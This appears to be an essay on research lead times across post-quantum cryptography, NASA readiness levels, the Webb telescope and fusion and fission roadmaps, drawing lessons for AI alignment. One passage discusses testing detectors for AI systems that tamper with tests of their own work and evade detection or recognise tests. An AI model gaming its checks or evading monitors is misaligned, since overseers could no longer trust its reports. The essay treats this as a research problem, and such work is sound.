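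*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget office (Vought, 2026), describes SLH-DSA as a robust fallback that doesn't depend on lattices, but that signs slowly and produces signatures of tens of kilobytes. Regenscheid (2026), in slides from NIST, lists signatures of 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, which is lattice-based, compared with 384 bytes for a common form of RSA. He expects the difference to cause trouble where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation or messages between cars.

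In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM in key agreement. The anonymous web guide *NIST post quantum cryptography migration 2026* expects the finished standard in 2027. Until then, NIST has no standard from a second mathematical family for key agreement, even though breaking key agreement would let attackers decrypt traffic they had already recorded.

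### The machine needed has shrunk

How soon a quantum computer can break current codes depends on how fast engineers can build larger machines and on the machine size the attack requires, which has fallen sharply.

Physical qubits make an error in roughly one operation in a thousand, and factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Designers therefore spread each reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds of physical ones. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the attack would need 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under one million with the same assumptions about the hardware.

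Most of the saving came from three changes. Gidney replaced arithmetic on one huge number with many small calculations, each modulo a small prime, so the computer needs less working memory. He stored each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one. He also set aside less space for preparing the special states that the hardest operations use up.

Part of the reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. The 2019 design would use 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. The 2025 design would use some 900,000 qubits for about five days, or about 107 million qubit-hours. The number of qubits fell by more than 95%, but the total work fell by only a third. The 2025 design is still much better for an attacker, because building the machine is the hard part and someone who has stored a message for ten years can wait another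 week to read it.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he could see no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the assumptions about hardware. So far he has been right. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, reduced the running time to 2.7 days using his model of the machine, but still needed just under a million qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search guided by language models that reduced the number of the most resource-intensive operations to below a billion, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's design.

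Other researchers did change the assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses denser error correction, which requires links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on a type of superconducting qubit that naturally suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

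| Published | Hardware | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | same as 2019 | under 1 million | under a week |
| February 2026 | superconducting, long-range links | about 100,000 | nearly a month |
| March 2026 | movable atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | cat qubits | about 23,000 | 3.1 days |
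| November 2026 | same as 2019 | under 1 million | 2.7 days |

The smallest figures depend on the boldest assumptions. The cat-qubit design assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need 45,000 qubits if that time were an hour. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper mainly from Google, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write that a larger machine with simple wiring is probably easier to build than a Pinnacle device, in which each qubit connects to ten others. A planner can't dismiss the lower figures, but it would be wrong to read the table as a fall from 20 million qubits to 23,000.

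Babbush and colleagues also estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million qubits could break the elliptic curve behind Bitcoin in minutes. They think it is no longer prudent to explain improved attacks, so they withheld the details and published a cryptographic proof that they have them.

Babbush and colleagues also doubt that there will be much warning. Quantum computing advances in jumps as engineers overcome obstacles, so a laboratory that can break a toy 32-bit elliptic curve may soon be able to break a real 256-bit one. The last stages may also happen in secret. They conclude that by the time someone publicly breaks the toy curve, it might already be too late to switch. AI developers who wait for a clear demonstration of danger before they build a safeguard run a similar risk.

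### How official deadlines moved

In November 2024 NIST published a draft timetable that would discourage the old codes after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, an online discussion of the draft, Bernstein (2024) said he had hoped NIST would retire elliptic curves much faster. Gidney supported the dates in 2025. He didn't expect a quantum computer large enough to break these codes by 2030, but he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

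In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the migration. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The instructions Vought sent to agencies two days later are less strict, requiring new key agreement in the most important systems by 2030 but giving the least urgent systems until 2035. The main deadlines in December 2026 are as follows.

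| Who | What must change | By |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | new purchases | January 1, 2027 |
| Google | its own encryption | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | key agreement in priority systems | end of 2030 |
| UK organisations | highest-priority work | January 1, 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | signatures in priority systems | 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | remaining systems | 2035 |
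| US national security systems | everything | 2035 |

The order of the civilian deadlines fits Mosca's inequality, since recorded traffic makes key agreement more urgent than signatures.

Estimates of when a code-breaking machine will arrive are much vaguer than the deadlines. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. Nobody is known to have done it, which was the more likely outcome under his 2026 estimate. In June 2026 Vought wrote that the coming decade may bring a machine able to do it. The American government moved its deadline for priority systems without a firm date for the threat. This makes sense if switching late would be far worse than switching early, and falling estimates of how large the machine must be had made an unexpectedly early arrival more plausible.

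### AI systems begin to break the new codes

NIST is also running a later competition for additional signature designs. One candidate was HAWK, another lattice scheme, which had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

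Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the competition worked as intended. But one of the main reasons to trust any code is that experts have studied it without finding a weakness, and two years of such study is much less reassuring when an AI system can find one in less than three days.

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, the mathematics behind standards already in use. On November 30 it published four papers by an internal Claude model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Some of the panel's members had received the results two weeks earlier.

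The main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, including the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The number of steps it takes grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had believed possible. If an attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* squares the number of steps. If it takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps instead, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Anthropic's attack is of this second, "quasi-polynomial" type.

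The simple formula leaves out the real attack's enormous overheads. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, while cryptographers already regard 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations as out of reach. The two standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more lattice components, so the speed-up does not apply to them in the same way. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

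NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. CIRG was more guarded, saying that it expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It still advises organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old codes with far fewer resources. It also wants them to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems that let them replace a code quickly.

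CIRG strongly recommends that NIST standardise more designs from different families, even if they are less efficient. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two codes so that an attacker has to break both.

Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattice systems are secure, and asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they made. If a capable AI system makes a serious attempt to break a code and fails, cryptographers can gain in weeks some of the confidence that used to take years.

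### The call for a faster switch

On December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography immediately, explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some codes now in use. The NSA and two other American agencies added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies urged organisations to switch as soon as possible, and British officials confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat.

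Britain kept its dates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations with valuable data to act urgently and still aim for January 2031. NIST went further and called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

Nobody has published the discovery. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also suspects that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum method would not be urgent without a big advance in quantum hardware. His reading of some carefully worded statements is plausible but may be wrong.

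If he is right, the planners were preparing for the wrong threat, because Mosca's *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break current codes, and AI systems may break them first. Their preparation is still useful, since a weakness in elliptic curves would not necessarily affect lattices. But common hybrids combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, which is lattice-based, and if the curve fails they are only as strong as ML-KEM.

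### What the early start bought

The new codes are taking decades to reach users. Oded Regev introduced the lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2005, a reasonable starting point for the research. NIST opened its competition 11 years later and published the standards eight years after that. Deployment should take six more years in the most important American systems and 11 in the rest, if agencies meet their deadlines. The total lead time is therefore 25 to 30 years, with roughly 40% spent on research, 30% on standard-setting and 30% on deployment.

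These shares depend on the starting date. Counting from Shor's discovery in 1994 would raise the share of research to more than half. The stages also overlap, since some of the most valuable research consisted of attacks made during the competition. But standard-setting and deployment together take at least 14 years on any count, so even a design finished in 2016 would not have protected most systems before 2030.

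If NIST had waited for the December 2026 warning before inviting designs, it would have published standards in 2034 on the same schedule, and agencies would have protected their most important systems in about 2040. Starting early saved about ten years and gave cryptographers time to break Rainbow and SIKE before anyone depended on them.

The early start did not guarantee that the new codes will last, and it can't protect traffic that spies have already recorded. It may not even have been early enough, as the hospital example shows. AI might shorten the research and the search for weaknesses, but it would help less with the last stage, in which thousands of organisations have to find every place where they use the old codes and, in some cases, replace the hardware.

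## Spacecraft and weapons: proving a technology before depending on it

NIST gave cryptographers years to attack the new codes before anyone had to rely on them. Space engineers have an even stronger reason to test first, because they can rarely repair a spacecraft after launch. They must also decide when a new technology is proven enough for the rest of a design to depend on it. NASA developed a scale for this, which weapons buyers and many others now use too.

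### Nine levels of readiness

A *technology readiness level* (TRL) records how far engineers have proved a technology. Stan Sadin of NASA drew up the first version of the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and NASA later extended it to nine. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum* (Decker, 2008) lists NASA's definitions, which are roughly as follows.

| Level | What engineers have shown |
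|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle holds |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use |
| 3 | The critical function works in analysis and experiments |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype of the system, or of a major part, works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works in space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
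| 9 | The finished system has worked on a real mission |

The colours in the chip roadmaps showed whether anyone knew of a solution, while these levels show what tests have demonstrated.

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that decide whether the technology will work. Engineers can test a telescope mirror on the ground in a cold vacuum chamber, but some technologies have to be tested in space. Decker gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through droplets of liquid. It has to cope with weightlessness, vacuum and the temperatures of space at once, so a prototype must fly in space before the radiator can reach level 6.

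NASA requires a project to finish developing its critical technologies, usually to technology readiness level 6, before it starts building. A technology is critical if the system needs it and it is new or used in a new way. American law similarly requires an independent review to confirm that a major weapon's critical technologies have worked in a relevant environment before full development starts.

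This rule moves the need date from the launch to the start of building. Suppose NASA wants to launch a telescope in 2040 and needs six years to build it. The technologies must then reach level 6 by 2034. If the research takes eleven years, it must start by 2023.

### Does it help to start with mature technology?

The best-known evidence comes from GAO, which audits American federal programmes. In 1999 it compared four products whose developers had started with technologies at different levels of readiness. The *TRA Guide*, GAO's handbook on readiness assessments, repeats the results.

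| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Jaguar car from Ford | 8 | none | none |

Four products are too few to prove much. The two late ones were Army weapons and the two on time were commercial products, so the companies may have finished on time because they managed their projects better or attempted less. GAO also attributes part of the Comanche's trouble to changes in its scope, funding and pace.

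A larger Army programme, Future Combat Systems, was meant to link 14 weapon systems through one network. After five years, the programme was halfway through its schedule and had spent $12 billion, but 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It ended in 2011, and GAO blames technical problems, cost, the buying strategy and weak oversight.

Weapons buyers still often start programmes before the technologies are ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a fast-track route that should produce a working prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with several technologies at technology readiness level 6 or below, some as low as 3. In seven of the eight programmes still on the route, the technologies remain immature. One programme, which will put new engines in the B-52 bomber, now expects to take 14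 years from its start to produce its first usable aircraft.

GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. But the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have been easier to deliver than a new kind of missile, whatever the rule on technology maturity. Most of the evidence has the same problem, because programmes that start with mature technology also tend to be less ambitious.

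Eleven fast-track programmes started without listing their critical technologies. The Army identified those of its XM30 combat vehicle only seven years after putting it on the fast track, and several turned out to be immature. Until planners know which technologies a programme needs, they can't work out the latest date to start research on them.

NASA follows the rule more closely. According to GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*, nine of the 11 projects that reported critical technologies in 2024 had brought them to level 6 by their preliminary design review, although the projects rated their own technologies. Most of NASA's large projects now also run close to plan. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), most of the 18 in development reported no new delay or overrun in the past year. Their delays add up to 14 years and their cost overruns to $4.7 billion, but the Orion crew capsule accounts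 for almost three-quarters of the extra cost. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects had caused almost half of all overruns since 2009.

These figures are consistent with the rule helping, but they don't isolate its effect. The James Webb Space Telescope is a more informative case, because NASA followed the rule carefully and still launched it many years late.

### How Webb's technologies became ready

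NASA began planning the Webb telescope in 1996 as the successor to Hubble. To see the first galaxies, it would have to detect very faint infrared light. Warm objects give off infrared, so the telescope had to be extremely cold. Its mirror also had to be 6.5 metres wide, which meant making it in segments that could fold to fit inside a rocket.

The project identified ten technologies that it needed and did not have:

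- the mirror, the stable structure behind it, and a method of aligning its segments in space
- two kinds of infrared detector, and a chip to digitise their signals in the cold
- a cooler that could hold one instrument at about 6 degrees above absolute zero
- a switch to control the flow of heat from the instruments
- a coated membrane for the sunshield
- an array of tiny shutters that would let one instrument study 100 objects at once

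Some of these were large advances. Decker reports that the best earlier coolers for such low temperatures used about 100 times as much power for the same cooling.

NASA used competition to develop the mirror. In 1999 it paid five companies to study designs, then chose three to build test mirrors. In 2003 the project chose beryllium, a light metal, over glass because beryllium performs better in the cold. Reviewers put the mirror at level 5.5 that year. To reach level 6, engineers still had to show that a complete segment could survive the shaking of launch, which took more than three years. *JWST primary mirror technology development lessons learned* (2010) dates level 6 to 2007, eleven years after the project began.

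NASA had planned to decide in January 2007 whether to start building the Webb telescope. It postponed the decision to July 2008, but the project still asked reviewers to judge the technologies in January 2007. Decker says their report, dated April 2007, found all ten at level 6. *NASA Review Board Validates New Technologies*, from Northrop Grumman, the telescope's main contractor, lists nine, and the company expected the cooler to reach level 6 within months. On either count, Webb's technologies were ready or nearly ready more than a year before NASA committed to building the telescope.

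### Why Webb still launched late

Webb launched on 25 December 2021. Each delay had a different mix of causes.

| Launch date moved from | To | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | June 2014 | roughly 3–7 years | slow research, too little money, management |
| June 2014 | October 2018 | 52 months | unrealistic budget, postponed work |
| October 2018 | March 2021 | 29 months | errors and problems in assembly and testing |
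| March 2021 | December 2021 | 9 months | the pandemic, technical problems |

GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) gives NASA's first estimates of the launch date, which ranged from 2007 to 2011. Slow research was clearly part of the reason NASA missed those dates. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010), which NASA appointed after a senator asked for an inquiry, found that developing the new technologies between 2002 and 2008 took longer than forecast. The panel also thought the project had been right to develop them before committing to a cost and a launch date.

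The panel blamed the next delay on budgeting and management. When NASA approved construction in 2008, its leaders thought they had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that they had no chance. The project had not estimated its costs from the bottom up, and it stayed within each year's budget by postponing work, which typically made that work cost two to three times as much.

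Problems then arose in putting the telescope together, and NASA (2018) published a review board's report on them. Technicians damaged valves in the propulsion system by cleaning them with a solvent that nobody had checked with the manufacturer. SpacePolicyOnline's *Much-Delayed James Webb Space Telescope Gets Delayed Yet Again* attributes nine months of delay to that error alone. Another technician wired a test incorrectly, and the inspector took his word that it was right. Engineers also left some nuts on the sunshield covers too loose to lock, and found loose parts in the spacecraft after a test with intense sound.

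The board's chairman, Young (2018), told Congress that the 29-month delay had five causes: human errors, undetected faults, excessive optimism, system complexity, and a lack of experience with parts such as the sunshield. A technology can pass its readiness test and still cause trouble, as the sunshield did. NASA had brought the coated membrane to level 6, but the complete sunshield was the size of a tennis court and had to unfold in space. The whole telescope was so large that engineers could hardly test it unfolding in a vacuum chamber.

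Research therefore explains part of the delay up to 2008 but little of the seven and a half years of delay that followed. NASA had planned to build the telescope in about six years, so the later delay was longer than the entire planned construction period. According to GAO, Webb's cost has grown 95% since 2009, almost as much as the Comanche's, even though Webb's technologies were mature when construction began and the Comanche's were not.

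The early research was still worthwhile. Webb has worked very well since 2022, and a failure of the mirror or the cooler during assembly would probably have made the delays worse. But a planner looking only at readiness levels in 2007 would have thought the hardest part was over, when the launch was still almost 15 years away. Webb took about 25 years from 1996 to launch, and research to level 6 took eleven of them, or a little over 40%. This is close to the share of research in post-quantum cryptography.

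### What readiness levels leave out

Critics of the scale complain that someone has to judge whether a test environment was relevant and whether a prototype was realistic enough. Project teams have an interest in judging generously. The disagreement over Webb's cooler may have been only about timing, but it shows that people in the same review can report different results. The usual remedy is an independent panel, which NASA used for Webb and American law requires for major weapons. GAO also values informal assessments by project teams, as long as managers use them to find problems rather than to justify a large commitment.

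The scale can also hide problems of integration, because a telescope made of ten parts at level 6 is not necessarily at level 6 itself. Levels 7 to 9 require tests of whole systems, but the rule lets a project start building at level 6, before those tests. NASA often builds only one of each spacecraft, so the first test of the complete system in space may be the mission itself. Some organisations therefore assess the readiness of the whole system as well as its parts.

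The levels' most serious weakness for deciding when to start research is that a planner can't tell from one level how long the next will take. Webb's mirror rose by about two and a half levels between 1996 and 2003, then took more than three years to rise by the last half level. There is no reason to expect each step to take the same time, since the levels only put kinds of evidence in order. Some steps also require a fixed amount of time. NASA is developing a solar-powered electric thruster that must pass a 3.5-year life test, and GAO reports that late changes to the contract and requirements helped delay the start of that test.

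GAO describes several methods that try to fill this gap. One, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, is an assessment of what work would raise a technology to the next level, how long it would take, what it would cost and how likely it is to fail. Another rates the difficulty from 1 to 5. Both are sensible, but the people using them still have to guess how long new research will take. The panel that reviewed Webb in 2010 said such predictions are difficult.

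Forecasts can remain poor even after the research is over. In 2018 Young gave the new launch date of March 2021 an 80% chance if NASA carried out his board's recommendations. By October 2019 the project put the chance at 12%, according to GAO.

### How NASA chose what to develop

A readiness level describes one technology, but an agency also has to decide which of hundreds to fund. In 2010 NASA drafted 14 roadmaps, each covering a field such as propulsion, robotics or life support. It asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review them and set priorities.

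The council's panels scored 295 technologies. They gave the most weight to how much a technology would improve NASA's missions, and also considered its uses elsewhere, its technical risk, and the time and effort it would take. The panels rated 83 technologies as high priorities, and a steering committee reduced these to 16 for the next five years. A second review in 2016 used much the same method for technologies that NASA had added since.

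Other fields can learn most from how the panels treated risk. They gave the best scores to technologies with moderate to high risk, because industry or a particular mission could finish very low-risk work when it needed the result, and very high-risk research was unlikely to succeed at a reasonable cost. The council also advised NASA to spend about a tenth of its technology budget on ideas at levels 1 and 2, which might otherwise lose out to projects closer to use.

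This method works best when planners know roughly which missions they want to fly. It is less useful for alignment research, where a very risky project may deserve support because nobody has a safer way to solve the same problem.

### Readiness levels for AI

Several researchers have adapted the scale to machine learning. In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues proposed ten levels, from 0 for basic research to 9 for a system in use. They expect projects to move down the scale as well as up, for example when a model that worked in the laboratory fails on real data. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had earlier argued that a level means little unless one also states how general the system is. A speech recogniser might be at level 9 for transcribing dictated letters in a quiet room but much lower for following any conversation anywhere.

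Both ideas apply to alignment methods, although both scales mainly concern whether an AI product does its job. Take a method for detecting when an AI system tampers with the tests of its own work. At level 3, it might catch a small model that researchers have trained to tamper. For level 6, it would have to work in conditions that match its real use in several ways:

- The model should be about as capable as the ones the method will guard.
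- It should have learned to tamper during ordinary training, since tampering that researchers planted may be easier to find.
- It should have some reason to avoid detection, and should not be able to tell that it is in a test.
- Some of its tasks should be too hard for human supervisors to check, with the right answers known to the researchers by other means.

Researchers can meet some of these conditions today, but nobody can test a method on a model more capable than any that exists. Space engineers, by contrast, can send a prototype into space years before the mission. Alignment researchers can use substitutes, such as a weaker model that a rival team has trained to escape detection, but they have to design them by guessing what more capable models will be like.

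A method may also lose its readiness level when a more capable model arrives. Engineers call a technology that has worked in use "heritage", and GAO notes that it may count as a critical technology again if its new environment differs from the one it was qualified for. By the same reasoning, a detector that has worked for years on one generation of models is still unproven on the next.

The last test can therefore happen only after a developer has trained the new model. To apply NASA's rule, the developer has to leave time between training the model and relying on it, and be willing to wait if the method fails. Alignment researchers would need to have everything else ready before then.

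## Nuclear energy: roadmaps whose dates depended on money

Tight budgets caused some of Webb's delay, but NASA had at least committed to building it. Planners of new kinds of nuclear reactor have often had to set dates before any government agreed to pay for the work. American fusion researchers dealt with this in 1976 by publishing a separate date for each level of funding.

Today's nuclear power stations use fission, in which heavy atoms such as uranium split and release energy. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees, so most designs use magnetic fields to keep it away from the reactor walls. The leading design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that Soviet physicists developed.

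### Five schedules for one power plant

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives five schedules, called Logics, for reaching a demonstration power plant. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the plant starts up.

| Schedule | Pace | Total cost | Plant starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | research at an arbitrary level | not given | possibly never |
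| Logic II | moderate growth, projects wait for funds | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| Logic III | aggressive | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| Logic IV | accelerated | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
| Logic V | maximum effective effort | $20.1 billion | about 1990 |

Logic II would finish twelve years later than Logic IV and cost $1.5 billion more, because laboratories cost money to run every year. Going faster than Logic IV would also cost more. Logic V would add $5.4 billion and save only about three years.

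The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. The government would finish the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in 1981, a larger test reactor in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration plant in 1998.

Besides money, Logic III assumed "adequate progress" in physics and engineering. The planners scheduled a 1979 review to rate progress in each as good, fair or poor. The plant would start in 1995 in their optimistic case and in 2005 in their pessimistic one. People who quote the plan today usually mention the budgets but not this ten-year range.

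### What the government spent

In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build the plant. Stephen Dean (2004) recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the government never carried it out. He had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he knew the subject well and had a stake in how people judged it.

The yearly figures in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* add up to about $4.6 billion for 1978 to 1998, in 1978 dollars, which is 30% of the cost of Logic III. In 1978 the government spent $332 million, compared with the $410 million that Logic III required. In 1995, when spending on the demonstration plant was due to peak, it spent about $166 million instead of $1,041 million. From 1980 on, it spent less than even Logic II required.

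The government took 21 years to spend what it would have spent in eight under Logic III. Under that plan, the money would have paid for TFTR and the test reactor after it, but the United States built TFTR and not the test reactor.

### Was money the only problem?

Fusion researchers often say that nobody tested the forecast because the money never came. The physicist Steven Cowley gave the best-known version in a *New Yorker* interview, saying the country spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger, 2021).

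The budget figures support him. But if nobody tested the forecast, we can't assume that it would have come true. Governments did pay for several large fusion machines, whose records give some idea of what more money would have achieved.

TFTR is the best evidence for the defence. It first ran in December 1982, only about a year and a half after its due date of mid-1981. Dean reports that TFTR and its European counterpart, JET, each came close to releasing as much fusion energy as the heating put in. By the mid-1990s, he reports, they had produced more than 10 million watts between them for a few seconds at a time.

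But the physics was harder than it had looked. In the early 1980s, researchers found that a tokamak holds its heat less well as they heat it more strongly. In 1982, a German group unexpectedly found a way to run a tokamak that roughly doubled how long the fuel kept its heat. Designers of later tokamaks relied on this discovery, but no amount of funding could have guaranteed when it would happen.

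Laser fusion missed its target date even though its funding was more secure. The American weapons programme paid for the National Ignition Facility, a multibillion-dollar laser that compresses a small pellet of fuel. Dean wrote in 2004 that the goal was to ignite a pellet in about 2010. Builders finished the laser in 2009, but researchers did not achieve ignition until December 2022, about twelve years late, largely because the pellets compressed less evenly than computer models had predicted.

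The most important case is ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, which should show that fusion can release far more energy than the heating systems put into the plasma. ITER (2024) compares the project's 2016 schedule with the new one.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
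| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

The nine-year figure exaggerates the delay to the science. The first operation planned for 2025 was a brief test at low energy, while the one planned for 2034 will use a more complete machine and begin 27 months of research. The date for using deuterium-tritium fuel still slipped by four years in the eight years between the schedules.

In slides on the new schedule, Becoulet blames the delay on late deliveries of parts such as the vacuum vessel, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans, but does not list a lack of money. The designers also changed the lining of the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, partly because beryllium is toxic and produces dust, according to ITER's 2023 annual report. Gizmodo reports that ITER's director said in 2024 that the project had publicly ruled out the 2025 date as early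 as October 2020. Its managers therefore left a date they knew was wrong in the official schedule for almost four years.

ITER's experience makes the 1976 schedule look very tight. The planners allowed six or seven years for each large machine after TFTR, while ITER's builders began construction in 2010 and expect to start research in 2034, 24 years later. ITER is much larger than the test reactor in the 1976 plan, and sharing the work among many countries has slowed it down. A well-funded national project would probably have been faster, though it would still have had to solve many of the same problems. The 1976 planners also left almost no time to learn from one machine before designing the next, since they meant to start the larger test reactor in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run, and each later machine in the year its predecessor was finished.

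On this evidence, full funding would probably have brought fusion power much closer, or shown decades ago that tokamaks were impractical. It probably would not have produced a power plant by 1998.

### What a conditional date means

Each Logic gives a *conditional date*, the year something will be ready if somebody funds the work at a given level. Such a forecast can be wrong only if the work gets that funding. If the government had followed Logic III in full and had no plant in 1998, the planners would have been wrong. Since it spent 30% of the money, the missing plant does not show that they were.

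Readers can score a conditional date fairly only if they know exactly what event the planners expected, by when, with how much money in each year, and after which technical results. The 1976 plan is unusually good because it gives all four. If the planners had published only "1998", they could have blamed any delay on the budget, critics could have replied that a competent planner would have foreseen the cuts, and neither side could have shown that it was right. An early success would have been just as hard to judge, because the planners might have received more money than they expected.

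A conditional date also leaves out how likely the condition is to be met, which other people need to know. An electricity company that wanted to know in 1976 whether to expect fusion power by 1998 also had to estimate how likely the government was to pay for it. Suppose Logic III had a one in five chance of receiving its budget, a one in two chance of finishing on time if it did, and no chance without the budget. The chance of a plant by 1998 would then be one in ten, even though the plan gave that year as its reference date. The planners published no such probabilities, and they noted that other people would decide the funding.

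Alignment researchers who expect a method to take three years should likewise state how many people, how much computing power and which models they would need. A wrong estimate matters more for them than for fusion researchers, because a safeguard may not be useful if it arrives twenty years late, while fusion power still would be.

### Six new kinds of fission reactor

Fission planners faced the same problem but stated their conditions less precisely. In 2000 a group of countries began planning a fourth generation of reactors, to follow the types already in use or on sale. More than 100 experts from ten countries considered nearly 100 ideas, from which the countries chose six. The Generation IV International Forum's *A Technology Roadmap for Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2002) estimates when each would be ready to deploy.

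The six differ mainly in the fluid that carries heat out of the reactor. Most existing reactors use ordinary water, while the new ones would use liquid metal, gas, molten salt or water at extreme pressure. Several are fast reactors, which use faster neutrons and can turn the common form of uranium into fuel.

The planners divided the research into a viability phase, to find out whether the main ideas worked, and a performance phase, to test them at engineering scale. In January 2014, the forum published an update with revised dates. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, lists the changes. The table shows when each system was due to finish the performance phase, and what had been built by late 2026.

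| Reactor | Deployable by (2002) | Research done (2002) | Research done (2014) | Examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-cooled fast | 2015 | 2015 | 2022 | two large plants running in Russia |
| Very-high-temperature | 2020 | 2015 | 2025 | a plant with a lower temperature running in China |
| Lead-cooled fast | 2025 | 2020 | 2021 | one under construction in Russia |
| Supercritical-water-cooled | 2025 | 2020 | 2025 | none |
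| Gas-cooled fast | 2025 | 2020 | 2030 | none |
| Molten salt | 2025 | 2020 | 2030 | a small experimental reactor in China |

In little more than eleven years, the planned end of research slipped by an average of about seven years. The Generation IV International Forum still kept all six systems, according to its *2013 GIF Annual Report*. In 2002 the planners had doubted that all six would find partners, because the research for each would cost roughly a billion dollars.

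Some of the original dates were inconsistent. The roadmap allows at least six years after the research for licensing, building and running a demonstration plant. A reactor whose research ended in 2020 could not be ready before 2026, yet the planners expected four such reactors by 2025. They also gave the same year for the end of research on the sodium-cooled reactor and for its deployment.

The stated conditions are too vague to settle whether the planners were wrong. In slides presented that September, the U.S. Department of Energy (2002) said that the schedules "assume steady progress and ample funding" and that the costs include nothing for setbacks. The planners estimated the cost of research on each system, from $610 million for sodium to $1 billion for molten salt. But each country could choose which systems to support, and nobody had defined "ample", so a supporter can blame every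 missed date on a lack of money.

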